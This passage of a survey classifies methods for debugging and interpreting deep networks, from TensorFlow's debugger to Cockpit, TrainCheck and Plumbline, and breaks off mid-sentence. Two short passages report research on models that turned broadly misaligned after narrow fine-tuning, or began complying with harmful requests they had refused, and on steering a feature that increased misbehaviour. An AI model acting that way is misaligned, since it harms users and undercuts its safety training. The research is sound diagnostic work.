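# A taxonomy of methods for debugging and interpreting deep neural networks

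## What the methods look at, and when

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by an automatic procedure. Programmers choose how the network's parts connect and which examples the procedure uses, but nobody writes the rule that the finished network follows to tell a dog from a wolf or pick the next word of a sentence. Reading the code therefore does not explain why the network gives a correct answer, and there may be no faulty line to find when the answer is wrong.

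*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers looked for readable structure inside small networks as early as the 1980s. The effort grew once deep networks began to work well, and it has produced techniques that look very different from one another. One draws a graph of the program's operations, another lays a heat map over a photograph, and a recent one describes a list of numbers in a paragraph of English.

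### Networks, activations and training

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the layer's activation, which the next layer takes as its input. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input to the network.

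Training sets the weights. A loss function turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a single number. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the loss is about 0.1 at a probability of 90%, 0.7 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. The gradient of the loss is how much it changes when a weight changes slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

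$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this update for one batch of examples after another, and a full pass through the training data is called an epoch. Some interpretation methods use the same calculus. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel, with the weights held fixed, estimates how sensitive that output is to that pixel.

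Many of the older methods were built for image classifiers like the one Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the map coarser and less dependent on exact position. Four more layers process the maps from the layer below in much the same way, and the last layers combine the results into a probability for each of 1,000 classes. Training on 1.3 million images took 70 epochs, or about 12 days on one graphics card of the time.

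A language model of the transformer type works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and then adds to that vector layer by layer. Within each layer an attention part moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a part known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

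$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ add. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. The training loss is the same negative logarithm as before, averaged over the positions in the text, with the token that really came next in the role of the correct class.

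The residual stream matters for interpretation because layers communicate only through it. Since the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each part of the network contributed to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful, so researchers look for features, which are often directions in the space that represent something in the data.

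### Debugging and interpreting

*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024), which presents a visual debugging tool of the same name, defines debugging a deep learning model as finding and fixing errors in its architecture, behaviour or training data, during or after training. The paper adds that an error in a network often has no definite connection to its source. A classifier may confuse two diseases because it has too few layers or because its training images are mislabelled, and the symptom can look the same in both cases.

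Interpreting is harder to define. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, found no agreed definition, and usage still varies. A workable definition of interpreting a network is describing its computation in terms that people understand.

Debugging and interpretation overlap, but they aren't the same. An alarm that goes off when the loss becomes infinite helps with debugging but doesn't explain what the network has learned. Someone who studies how a strong chess program chooses its moves, hoping to learn chess from it, is interpreting the program without trying to fix a fault. But *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) attributes the rapid spread of interpretation methods to experts who had to analyse and debug their own networks.

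Zeiler and Fergus give an early example of using interpretation for debugging. They made pictures of what the filters responded to in the network that had set the record on the ImageNet image benchmark in 2012. The first-layer filters picked up very coarse and very fine patterns and almost nothing in between. The second-layer pictures showed artefacts caused by moving the first-layer filters four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time, which made the pictures cleaner and the classification more accurate. Accuracy figures alone would have shown that the network could be improved, but not which part to change.

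### Two clocks

"Real-time" can mean during the training run, which may last days or months, or during the processing of a single input, which may take a fraction of a second. A method can be real-time in one sense but not the other. For example, a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, usually works on a finished model, so it is a-posteriori with respect to training. But it can run while the model is writing an answer.

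Surveys tend to classify methods by their timing relative to either training or the processing of an input, but not both. Hohman and colleagues sort visual tools by whether developers use them during or after training. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, sorts models by whether people can read their states before, during or after the processing of an input. A decision tree goes under "before" because people can read its rules before any input arrives. Yang argues that readings obtained after processing come too late to stop unsafe output. But Yang also counts the production of one token as a complete pass, and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, so a reading that comes too late for one token can still come early in the answer.

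Each combination of clock and timing has a familiar use:

- **Live, training.** TensorBoard, the display that comes with Google's TensorFlow software, redraws charts of the loss and the accuracy as a run proceeds. Hohman and colleagues describe what developers look for in such charts: whether the model has begun to learn at all, whether it is near its best, and whether it has started to memorise its training examples. A developer who sees a bad run early can stop it and save the computing time.
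- **Afterwards, training.** Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* concerns a 7-billion-parameter language model, OLMo 2, that came out of a late stage of training willing to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used probes to trace the change back to particular training examples. When they removed those examples and retrained, the behaviour became much rarer.
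- **Live, one input.** A debugging tool for self-driving vehicles marks the parts of the camera image that contributed to the network's output, quickly enough to keep up with the network.
- **Afterwards, one input.** Researchers who had trained a network to estimate population from satellite images went back to the places with the largest errors. Three of them were an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World, all full of buildings and without a single registered resident. Hohman and colleagues take the case as a sign that the network had picked up something real about human settlement.

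The last case also shows that an apparent error can come from a mismatch between the question and the data. The network predicted population from buildings, but the census counts people only where they sleep.

### Object, scope, origin and form

Methods also differ in what they explain. For a photograph that a network labels "zebra", input attribution shows which pixels mattered, perhaps those on the animal's flank. A concept method tests whether the network represents "striped" and whether that affects the label. A method aimed at the internal computation is meant to trace the route from edges to stripes to "zebra". Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no name in any human language. Such concepts are a problem for any method that starts from a list of words. Debugging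 tools may examine the program's operations or the course of the training run instead of a finished model.

Methods also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one input, while a global one concerns behaviour across inputs. Zeiler and Fergus sought a global account of a filter by gathering the nine image patches that most excited it from a whole validation set. In one case the patches seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstructed pictures showed that the filter responded to grass in the background, which a single image would not have been enough to establish.

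Most methods are post hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to a finished model that wasn't designed with them in mind. This is convenient because the model needs no change. However, the explanation comes from the method rather than the model and may not match the model's reasoning, a drawback that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes for heat maps and similar aids in diagnosis. How well an explanation matches the model's reasoning is called faithfulness.

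Intrinsic methods try to make explanations faithful from the start by building interpretability into a model's design or training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. It has a concept module between the main body of the network and the output layer, so each candidate token's score splits exactly into contributions from concepts and a remainder. Training required labels for more than 33,000 concepts, which they built a separate system to produce. The model came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of comparable open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The old assumption that an interpretable model must be much weaker therefore looks doubtful, at least at this size. However, the exact split does not guarantee that each concept means what its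 label suggests, and the remainder has no labels.

The output can be a data-flow graph, a picture, a number, text or a causal graph. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists output type as a separate category, alongside scope and timing. Output type is the easiest property to see and probably the least informative, since two heat maps can look alike but come from quite different calculations. None of these properties determines the others. For this reason, *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses its categories as tags rather than arranging them in a tree, and a method can have several tags even within one category.

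### Descriptions and tests

A heat map or a probe's reading describes something about a network. Testing whether the output depends on what is described requires an intervention, which means changing something and observing what happens.

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face but not the ball in the picture, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the top answer became "tennis ball". In another photograph, of a car with lettering on it, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering. The classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel, so looking only for the strongest activation would have identified the wrong part of the car.

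Probe results can be misread in the same way. Madsen and colleagues note that a successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene inside the network. They may remove a component's contribution (ablation), replace an activation with one recorded on another input (patching), or add a feature's direction to the activations and see how the behaviour changes (steering).

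Interventions cost more than descriptions, so in practice a cheap estimate often picks the candidates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, worked at OpenAI on a language model that, after extra training to give inaccurate health information, misbehaved on unrelated subjects too. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, typically gave them about two million features, far too many to test one at a time. For each feature $i$ they estimated how much the loss on a bad answer would rise if the feature went back to its average level:

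$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

In this formula, $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$. A large positive value means the feature was active and the bad answer would have been less likely without it. The estimate needs only one gradient for all the features, so it takes little compute. It is a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate where the gradient changes a lot between $\bar a$ and $a$.

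They computed the difference in this score between bad and good answers to the same prompts, over 35 pairs, and kept the top 100 features. Then they steered with each one and had another model grade the results. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. The first list contained more features that could push a model toward or away from misbehaviour, which suggests that the features that differ most are often not the ones that cause it. Adding the top feature on the first list, which they named "provocative", to the well-behaved model increased misaligned behaviour by 53%.

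That is good evidence that the feature can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the behaviour normally arises, because the model may also produce it in other ways. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that changing a behaviour through an intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying its mechanism does.

### The nine cases

The taxonomy classifies the nine methods below, which range from TensorFlow's debugger to the activation readers of 2026. Only concept bottleneck models, which route a prediction through named concepts, are intrinsic. "Descriptive" refers to a method's output on its own, before any follow-up intervention.

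| Case | When | What it explains | Scope | Output | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow's graph visualiser and debugger | Live, training | The program's operations and values | One program or run | Data-flow graph, numbers | Descriptive |
| Cockpit and TrainCheck | Live, training | The health of the training run | One run | Charts, warnings | Descriptive |
| Feature visualisation | After training | What a unit or layer responds to | Global | Picture | Descriptive |
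| Input attribution | Usually after one input | Input features | Local | Heat map or scores | Mostly descriptive |
| TCAV and concept bottleneck models | After training; built in for bottlenecks | Named concepts | Global; local for bottlenecks | Numbers | Estimate for TCAV; bottlenecks allow a direct test |
| Sparse autoencoders | After training | Concepts without prior labels | Global dictionary, local readings | List of features | Descriptive until steering or ablation |
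| Attribution graphs | After one input | Internal computation | Local | Graph of causes | Estimated causes, some tested |
| Natural language autoencoders | After one input | The content of an activation | Local | Text | Descriptive |
| Probes and the Jacobian lens | Live, one input | Information in the activations | Local | Number or list of words | Descriptive |

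## Data-flow graphs: TensorFlow's graph visualiser and debugger

Some faults in a network are ordinary programming mistakes, such as putting an operation in the wrong place or taking the logarithm of zero. TensorFlow, the machine-learning library released by Google in 2015, comes with two tools for finding them. The Graph Visualizer draws the program's operations, and the TensorFlow Debugger, or tfdbg, shows the numbers that pass between them.

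Both tools work on a data-flow graph, whose nodes are operations and whose edges are tensors (arrays of numbers). For a layer that computes $Wx + b$, one node multiplies $W$ by $x$ and another adds $b$ to the product. *TensorFlow Debugger*, by Cai, Breck and colleagues, also describes two special types of node: variables, which hold the weights, and placeholders, where data enter. The edges show which results each operation has to wait for, so the software can spread the work over several processors or machines.

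### Making the graph legible

The graph contains far more detail than the code that produces it. Three lines of TensorFlow create an array of zeros, use it as the starting value of a weight matrix and log a histogram of the weights. Those lines produce five nodes: the zeros, the weights, an operation that assigns the zeros to the weights, an operation that reads the weights, and the histogram. A large model has thousands of nodes, and standard layout software produces a tangled diagram even for $Wx + b$.

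*Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes a visualiser that transforms the graph in several steps before drawing it. The visualiser first takes constants and logging operations out of the main drawing. Each connects to only one other node, so removing them doesn't break any path between the rest. The parts that compute gradients or save the model connect to almost every layer, so the visualiser also moves them to one side and leaves small icons where their links were.

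Next it groups the remaining operations by name. TensorFlow names can contain slashes, like file paths, so "weights/Assign" and "weights/read" both go into a box called "weights". That box may sit inside a larger one for the whole layer, and the user opens only the boxes of interest. The visualiser merges all the edges between two boxes into one, which reduces crossings. It also lays out each box separately, so opening one doesn't disrupt the rest of the layout. Finally, it highlights repeated structures, so a developer who expects a row of identical blocks can spot one that differs.

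The diagram depends heavily on the names given to operations. Wongsuphasawat and colleagues report that many users kept renaming operations until the diagram matched their own idea of the model, especially before showing it to others. This improves the diagram, but it also means the boxes reflect what the programmer believes. The edges are more reliable because they come from the program. One user valued being able to check the program's structure in this way, saying "it's good to verify that we got what we intended".

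The evidence that the visualiser helps comes largely from such feedback, which the team collected through a questionnaire at Google, mailing lists and public articles. It shows that people liked and used the tool, but not how many bugs they found with it. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2022), who proposed their own way of simplifying these graphs, judged TensorBoard's display too inefficient for large ones.

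### Looking inside a run

A diagram of the operations doesn't show what happens when they run. In the first version of TensorFlow, a program built the whole graph and then called `run` to execute it. *Debug TensorFlow Models with tfdbg* (Cai, 2017) explains that a Python debugger treats that call as a single statement and can't look inside it. A lower-level debugger can, but it doesn't organise its output by the network's operations.

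Cai and colleagues' debugger, tfdbg, adds two nodes to the graph on each edge that the developer wants to watch. One copies the tensor, and the other writes the copy to disk or sends it to another machine. Copying keeps the recorded value correct even if another part of the program changes the original tensor before the value is written or sent.

The developer can then set a condition for pausing between `run` calls. A common condition is that some tensor contains an infinity or a NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results. The condition can also depend on earlier calls. For example, the debugger can pause when the loss has started to rise, which is a simple version of the rules that tools like TrainCheck apply to a training run.

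The debugger also has a stepping mode, which executes part of the graph and lets the developer replace any intermediate value before continuing. This is an intervention in the sense used above, so the developer can use it to test a suspected cause. In the original design, stepping worked only on a single machine.

### One bug by hand

For one image, the classifier loss described earlier is a sum over all the classes:

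$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Only the correct class should contribute, because the formula multiplies every other term by zero.

Suppose there are two classes, the second is correct, and the network gives them scores of 0 and 110. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The first class gets a probability of about $e^{-110}$, or $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$. The smallest positive number that fits in the usual 32-bit format is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores 0. The classifier is right and the loss ought to be 0, but the program computes

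$$L = -(0 \cdot \log 0 + 1 \cdot \log 1) = -(0 \cdot (-\infty) + 0) = \text{NaN}$$

Zero times infinity is undefined, so the result is NaN, and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. One such image therefore makes the average loss for its whole batch NaN. The gradient is also NaN, because the derivative of $y \log p$ with respect to $p$ is $y/p$, which here is 0 divided by 0. The next update writes NaN into the weights, and after that the network's outputs are useless for every image.

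TensorFlow's *debug_mnist.py* (2016), which trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits, contains this bug on purpose. The first infinity appears in the fourth `run` call, which is the second training step because the program alternates between measuring accuracy and training.

A tutorial by TensorFlow hunts down the same bug in an updated program with Debugger V2, the successor to tfdbg. From the outside, the only symptom is the accuracy, which is 21.6% at first and then stays at 9.8%. (Zeros make up 9.8% of the standard test images, so a network that answered "0" every time would get exactly this score.)

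The debugger lists 499 alerts for NaN or infinite values. Clicking on them leads to the earliest bad tensor, number 88 of 600, which is the output of a logarithm. One of its 1,000 entries is minus infinity. The graph shows that the logarithm's only input is the tensor of predicted probabilities, number 85 on the list, which has one entry equal to 0. The debugger also stores the line of code that created each operation, which here is line 216 of the program.

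The tutorial's fix is to raise any probability below $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-6}$ before taking the logarithm. This gets rid of the NaN, but it has a drawback. If the correct class has a probability below that floor, a small change in the probability no longer changes the loss. The gradient is then zero, and the network learns nothing from its worst mistakes. The 2016 program recommends a built-in function instead, which avoids the problem by working from the scores $z_k$ directly:

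$$\log p_k = (z_k - m) - \log \sum_j e^{z_j - m}$$

Here $m$ is the largest score. In the example, the result for the first class is $-110$ instead of minus infinity, and zero times $-110$ is zero.

### Where the debugger stops

The original tfdbg could pause at the logarithm only in stepping mode. In the forum thread *Breakpoints on PyCharm while training with tf.estimator*, Roy (2017) complained that its filter for bad values never stopped the code. Cai replied that tfdbg lets the whole `run` call finish and then lists the tensors in chronological order, so the one that caused the problem is at the top. But Roy's program ended with TensorFlow's own error message about a NaN loss and never returned to the debugger.

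TensorFlow now also offers a simpler check that stops the program as soon as any operation produces a NaN or an infinity. It slows the program less than Debugger V2, but it doesn't keep a history that developers can also examine after the run, as Debugger V2 does. When TensorFlow's developers trained a transformer on a graphics card, Debugger V2 added 15% to the running time without recording any tensor values, and about 50% when it recorded even brief summaries of them. By default it saves only the last 1,000 tensors, so in a long run it may well discard the first bad one, which matters most. TensorFlow also lists the debugger as incompatible with saving and loading models, a serious handicap for training runs that last for weeks and need regular backups.

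The first bad value may not be the root cause. The 2016 program uses a learning rate of 0.025, which is 25 times the usual default for its optimiser, and large steps can easily produce extreme scores. A developer who traces the NaN to the logarithm and fixes the formula may still have a learning rate that is too high.

Developers need special debuggers less than they did in 2016. PyTorch, which most researchers now use, and TensorFlow 2 normally execute each operation as soon as Python reaches it, so an ordinary debugger can pause on any line and display the tensors. PyTorch also has an anomaly-detection mode, which raises an error when the gradient calculation produces a NaN and identifies the forward-pass operation whose gradient produced it.

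However, developers still compile their code into graphs to make it faster, which brings back the old difficulty. In JAX, another Google framework, an ordinary print statement inside a compiled function runs when JAX first builds the graph, not each time the graph runs. JAX has its own print function that does run each time. It also has a setting that checks results for NaN and, if it finds one, repeats the calculation one operation at a time to locate the source. Spinner and colleagues mention Netron, which draws the architecture of models from several frameworks and shows layers instead of single operations.

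### Attaching data to the architecture

Other tools use the graph to reach the activations. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed one such tool, *ACTIVIS*, with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. Clicking a layer opens a table with a column for each neuron and a row for each example or group of examples. Darker cells mean stronger activations.

Kahng and colleagues illustrate ActiVis with an imaginary user, Susan, whose network sorts questions into six categories. The network often misclassifies questions about numbers, such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", as requests for a description. Two correctly classified questions have very different activations in the last hidden layer from two misclassified ones. When Susan groups all the questions that begin with "What is", she sees no clear pattern, which suggests that the network hasn't learned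 to tell them apart. She then trains models that take longer phrases into account. The example shows how the tool is meant to work and isn't a test of it, but Facebook did adopt ActiVis on its machine-learning platform.

iNNspector, the visual debugger mentioned earlier, extends the idea in both directions. Its top level is a family tree of the models that a developer has tried, the middle level shows the layers of one model, and the bottom level shows neurons and the weights between them. The developer picks a tool, such as a histogram, and applies it to any part of the graph. The program can also colour the parts by how unusual their values are.

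In one use case, Spinner and colleagues examine a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The compressed numbers should follow a bell curve around zero. The colouring highlights two layers with lopsided activations, and a histogram shows that all the values are positive. Inside the layer, the graph shows the cause, a function the programmer had accidentally added that replaces negative numbers with zero.

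The user study is much less conclusive than this example. Four people with a background in deep learning took part in sessions of about two hours, using networks trained on handwritten digits. All four completed the first two tasks in 22 to 40 minutes. These tasks were comparing classifiers and balancing the two parts of an autoencoder's loss. The fastest participant was the least experienced and analysed the models in less depth than the others.

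Finding the misplaced function was an optional third task. It was easier than finding the bug from scratch because the researchers supplied the repaired model alongside the faulty one and asked what had changed. Participants found the difference by comparing the two graphs, but they saw little improvement from the repair, perhaps because both models produced blurry images.

Two of the four participants had also helped to define the tool's requirements, and nobody tried the same tasks with another tool. The study therefore supports the claim that developers can use iNNspector, but not the claim that they find faults faster with it. Storage is also a concern, since Spinner and colleagues trained 18 small models for the use cases and needed about 70 gigabytes to save each one 11 times. They accept that storing activations in advance may not be feasible for huge models.

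### What the values mean

The architecture graph is complete before training starts, and training usually doesn't change it. A network that has learned to recognise digits and one trained on randomly shuffled labels can have the same graph, with finite values on every edge. A developer can see that a hidden unit has an activation of 3.2 and that the next layer multiplies it by a certain weight, but can't tell from the graph whether that activation represents a closed loop, a slanted stroke or no feature that has a name.

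ActiVis gets closer to an answer only because the user supplies examples whose meaning is already known. Graphs of learned features, such as the attribution graphs in the table above, look similar to data-flow graphs, but researchers have to find the features before they can draw the nodes.

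## Numerical checks during training: Cockpit and TrainCheck

A training run can go wrong while producing ordinary, finite numbers at every step. In 2022 Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for three and a half months. The software split most layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of the small normalisation layers on each one. Gradient clipping, which shrinks gradients that are too large, should have treated all the copies alike, but a bug switched it on for only the first GPU. The copies drifted apart for ten days before anyone noticed. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss and accuracy showed nothing abnormal.

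The loss probably looked normal because each GPU kept working with its own copy and the rest of the network adapted to it. Merging the copies into one model exposes the damage. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, where merging raised the loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

Sometimes the loss reveals a fault, but only to someone who knows what value to expect. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework that swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices when it loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so no size check failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, meaning the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 26 million instead of 23%. The loss then fell as expected, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

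### Vanishing gradients

The loss can also fall while part of the network learns almost nothing. Training software calculates gradients from the output backwards, and each layer multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends on its weights and on the slope of its non-linear function. If each of 20 layers halves the gradient, the first layer receives

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

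of it, or about a millionth. Under plain gradient descent, the first layer's weights then hardly move. The loss still falls because the last layers can learn something from the nearly random features that reach them. If each layer doubled the gradient instead, the first layer would receive a million times too much, and training would probably blow up.

The gradient can shrink by much more than half at each layer. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) gives the example of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that was once the usual choice. Its slope is at most 0.25, so 20 sigmoid layers shrink the gradient by a factor of about a trillion or more unless large weights compensate. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, avoids this problem because its slope is 1 for positive inputs.

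### Cockpit's instruments

*Cockpit* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) presents a tool that plots quantities like these while a PyTorch program trains. The paper compares two small image classifiers that were identical except that one used ReLU and the other the sigmoid. A histogram of all the gradient values looked similar for both, because most of the weights are in the layers near the output. Separate histograms for each layer showed that the gradients were practically zero in several layers of the sigmoid network.

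Ordinary training software computes only the average gradient over a batch. Cockpit also uses the gradient of each example, which shows how much the gradients differ within the batch. Other instruments measure the length of the average gradient (its norm), the size of each update and how far the weights have moved from their starting values. The ones that require more computation estimate curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes.

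One instrument, called alpha, measures how far each step goes along the loss. Cockpit fits a parabola to the loss along the direction of the step, using the losses and gradients at both ends and allowing for noise. If the step has length $s$ and the bottom of the parabola lies at distance $s^*$, then

$$\alpha = \frac{s}{s^*} - 1$$

A value near $-1$ means the step barely left its starting point, 0 means it reached the bottom, and 1 means it landed at the same height on the opposite side. Two runs can have nearly identical loss curves even though one is moving slowly down the side of a valley and needs a higher learning rate, while the other is jumping back and forth across it and needs a lower one.

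| Pattern in Cockpit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Gradients near zero in some layers | Vanishing gradients |
| Gradient values spread far beyond the usual range | Input data not scaled |
| Alpha close to −1, large gradient | Learning rate too low |
| Small updates, small gradient | A flat region of the loss |
| Large updates, but no growth in distance from the start | Bouncing without progress |
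| Strong disagreement between examples | A noisy gradient; a larger batch may help |

Unscaled data are easy to miss by eye. Image files often store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while the usual learning rates are suited to values between 0 and 1. Common plotting software rescales images automatically, so scaled and unscaled images look the same on screen, but training on them produces very different gradient histograms.

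Developers still have to interpret the readings. In tests on four problems, every good run had a median alpha above zero, so some overshooting worked better than stepping exactly to the bottom. Too much overshooting hurt, and the best alpha varied from problem to problem. In another run, the loss, the gradient norm and the distance from the start hardly changed for about 100 steps. A developer might have stopped the run, but the largest curvature was falling steadily, and the network then began to learn.

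Most of the instruments that need less computation added at most about 25% to the time for a step on a small image classifier. The basic set could run at every step without doubling the training time. The full set, which includes the largest curvature, was practical every 64 steps, and running any set once per epoch added almost no time. The examples show that Cockpit can display faults its designers already knew about. Schneider and colleagues did not test whether developers find unknown faults faster with it, and they suggest a larger user study.

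### Fixed rules and live questions

TheDeepChecker, a tool by Ben Braiek and Khomh, turns expert advice about such patterns into automatic rules. Some apply before training. An untrained classifier with ten equally common classes should give each a probability of about 10%, so its first loss should be about $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. If doubling the batch size doubles the loss, the program is adding up the losses instead of averaging them. The network should also be able to learn a handful of examples perfectly.

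During training, the tool flags a layer as dead if more than half of its neurons have output practically zero over the last ten steps. It flags a quantity as vanishing if the value at least halves at every step over a short window, and as diverging if the value at least doubles at every step. A single bad step doesn't trigger a flag because healthy networks often recover from one. Ben Braiek and Khomh decided not to build on TensorFlow's debugger because they considered it too slow for continuous checks.

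TheDeepChecker's rules were tested on faults planted in three small networks and on 20 real faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. TheDeepChecker detected unstable training more accurately than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger and covered more kinds of bugs. Its thresholds come from experience, and a difficult but healthy run may cross them, so users can change them.

Fixed rules and charts also fall short when the developer wants a quantity that the program isn't recording. *A System for Real-Time Interactive Analysis of Deep Learning Training* (Shah, Fernandez and Drucker, 2019) describes a developer who sees that the loss isn't falling, restarts the run to record gradients, suspects that they are vanishing, and restarts again to record the weights. The paper's tool, TensorWatch, puts a small agent inside the training process. The developer sends it a query from a notebook, and the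 agent calculates the answer at the end of each batch or epoch without stopping the run.

Variables add almost no overhead unless someone queries them, so a developer can make many available in advance. The paper demonstrates the system on handwritten digits but doesn't measure how much time it saves. Microsoft's summary, *TensorWatch*, also lists explaining predictions after training among its uses, so the tool as a whole doesn't fit neatly into either the during-training or the after-training category.

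### Rules learned from healthy runs

None of these thresholds would have caught the BLOOM bug, because the gradients and weights all had plausible sizes. The bug made two sets of numbers differ when they should have been equal. Jiang and colleagues designed TrainCheck to find rules like this equality, which they call training invariants, in programs that work correctly.

TrainCheck first records the function calls and the changes to the model and optimiser during some healthy runs. It then generates possible rules from five templates. For example, a rule might require that two variables are always equal, that one event happens during another, or that several calls come in a certain order. For each possible rule, it collects the cases where the rule held and those where it failed, and looks for a condition that separates them. If it can't find one, it discards the rule.

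In healthy training runs like BLOOM's, weights on different GPUs matched in only one case for every 38 in which they didn't. A tool that kept only common patterns would have discarded the rule that they should match. TrainCheck found that the rule holds when the software has marked the layer as not split across GPUs. It needed only a two-GPU run to infer this. In a reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third.

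Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, meaning faults that let training continue without an error message. TrainCheck detected 18, all within one step of the fault taking effect. It identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close to the cause in the other 8. Detectors that checked signals such as the loss for spikes, bad trends and anomalies together caught only two. Of the two errors TrainCheck missed, one made training stop too early and the other corrupted a saved copy of the model.

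The detection rate depends on having suitable examples to learn from. It averaged 82% with two healthy programs similar to the faulty one, but 76% with five tutorial programs picked at random, because few tutorials use specialised features.

On working programs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate was under 2% when it had learned from five or six examples and under 5% with two or three. But six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, so even a low rate can leave a developer with many false alarms to read. In one real case, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were genuine. Many of the rest were easy to dismiss, such as those reported because a language model didn't use a function found in the example network.

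That case was one of six bugs that TrainCheck helped to find. Users had reported the symptoms of all six, but nobody knew the causes. In this case, a user had created the optimiser before preparing the model for several GPUs. The preparation replaced the model's weights with new ones, so the optimiser kept updating the old ones.

With 100 rules in use, TrainCheck typically slowed training by less than 2%, though the slowdown reached 60% on a toy network with very short training steps. To save time, it compares short fingerprints of the weights instead of the weights themselves. It can therefore detect that two matrices differ but not whether a gradient is too small, so it can't replace Cockpit. TrainCheck also interferes with PyTorch's compiler, which many developers use to speed up training.

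### Very large runs

Learning from healthy programs is harder when a model is new. Wen and colleagues point out that different runs of a new model may share the same faulty code, so comparing them can miss the fault. Their system, Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production, compares each part of training with an independent reference. For one training step, it calculates

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

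where $g$ is the gradient for a group of weights and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient from the model's own published code. The check fails if $s$ is more than four times the difference that ordinary numerical noise produces. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one group of weights received eight times the correct gradient, which gives $s = 7$.

In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. Comparisons with a reference first revealed 29 of the silent problems, and test runs that checked only for stable training first revealed one. In another silent case, a low-precision number format rounded away most of the updates, so 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same while the loss looked normal. The faults occurred naturally rather than being planted, so the results don't show how many Plumbline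 missed.

Most of Plumbline's checks happen before the long training run starts. *TrainVerify* (2025) presents a stricter check of this kind, a mathematical proof that the plan for splitting a model across machines is equivalent to the original model. Neither method can rule out that a GPU will start producing wrong results weeks later.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, built a live check for such hardware faults, called AEGIS, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. One of its tests uses the fact that for matrices $A$ and $B$ and a column of ones,

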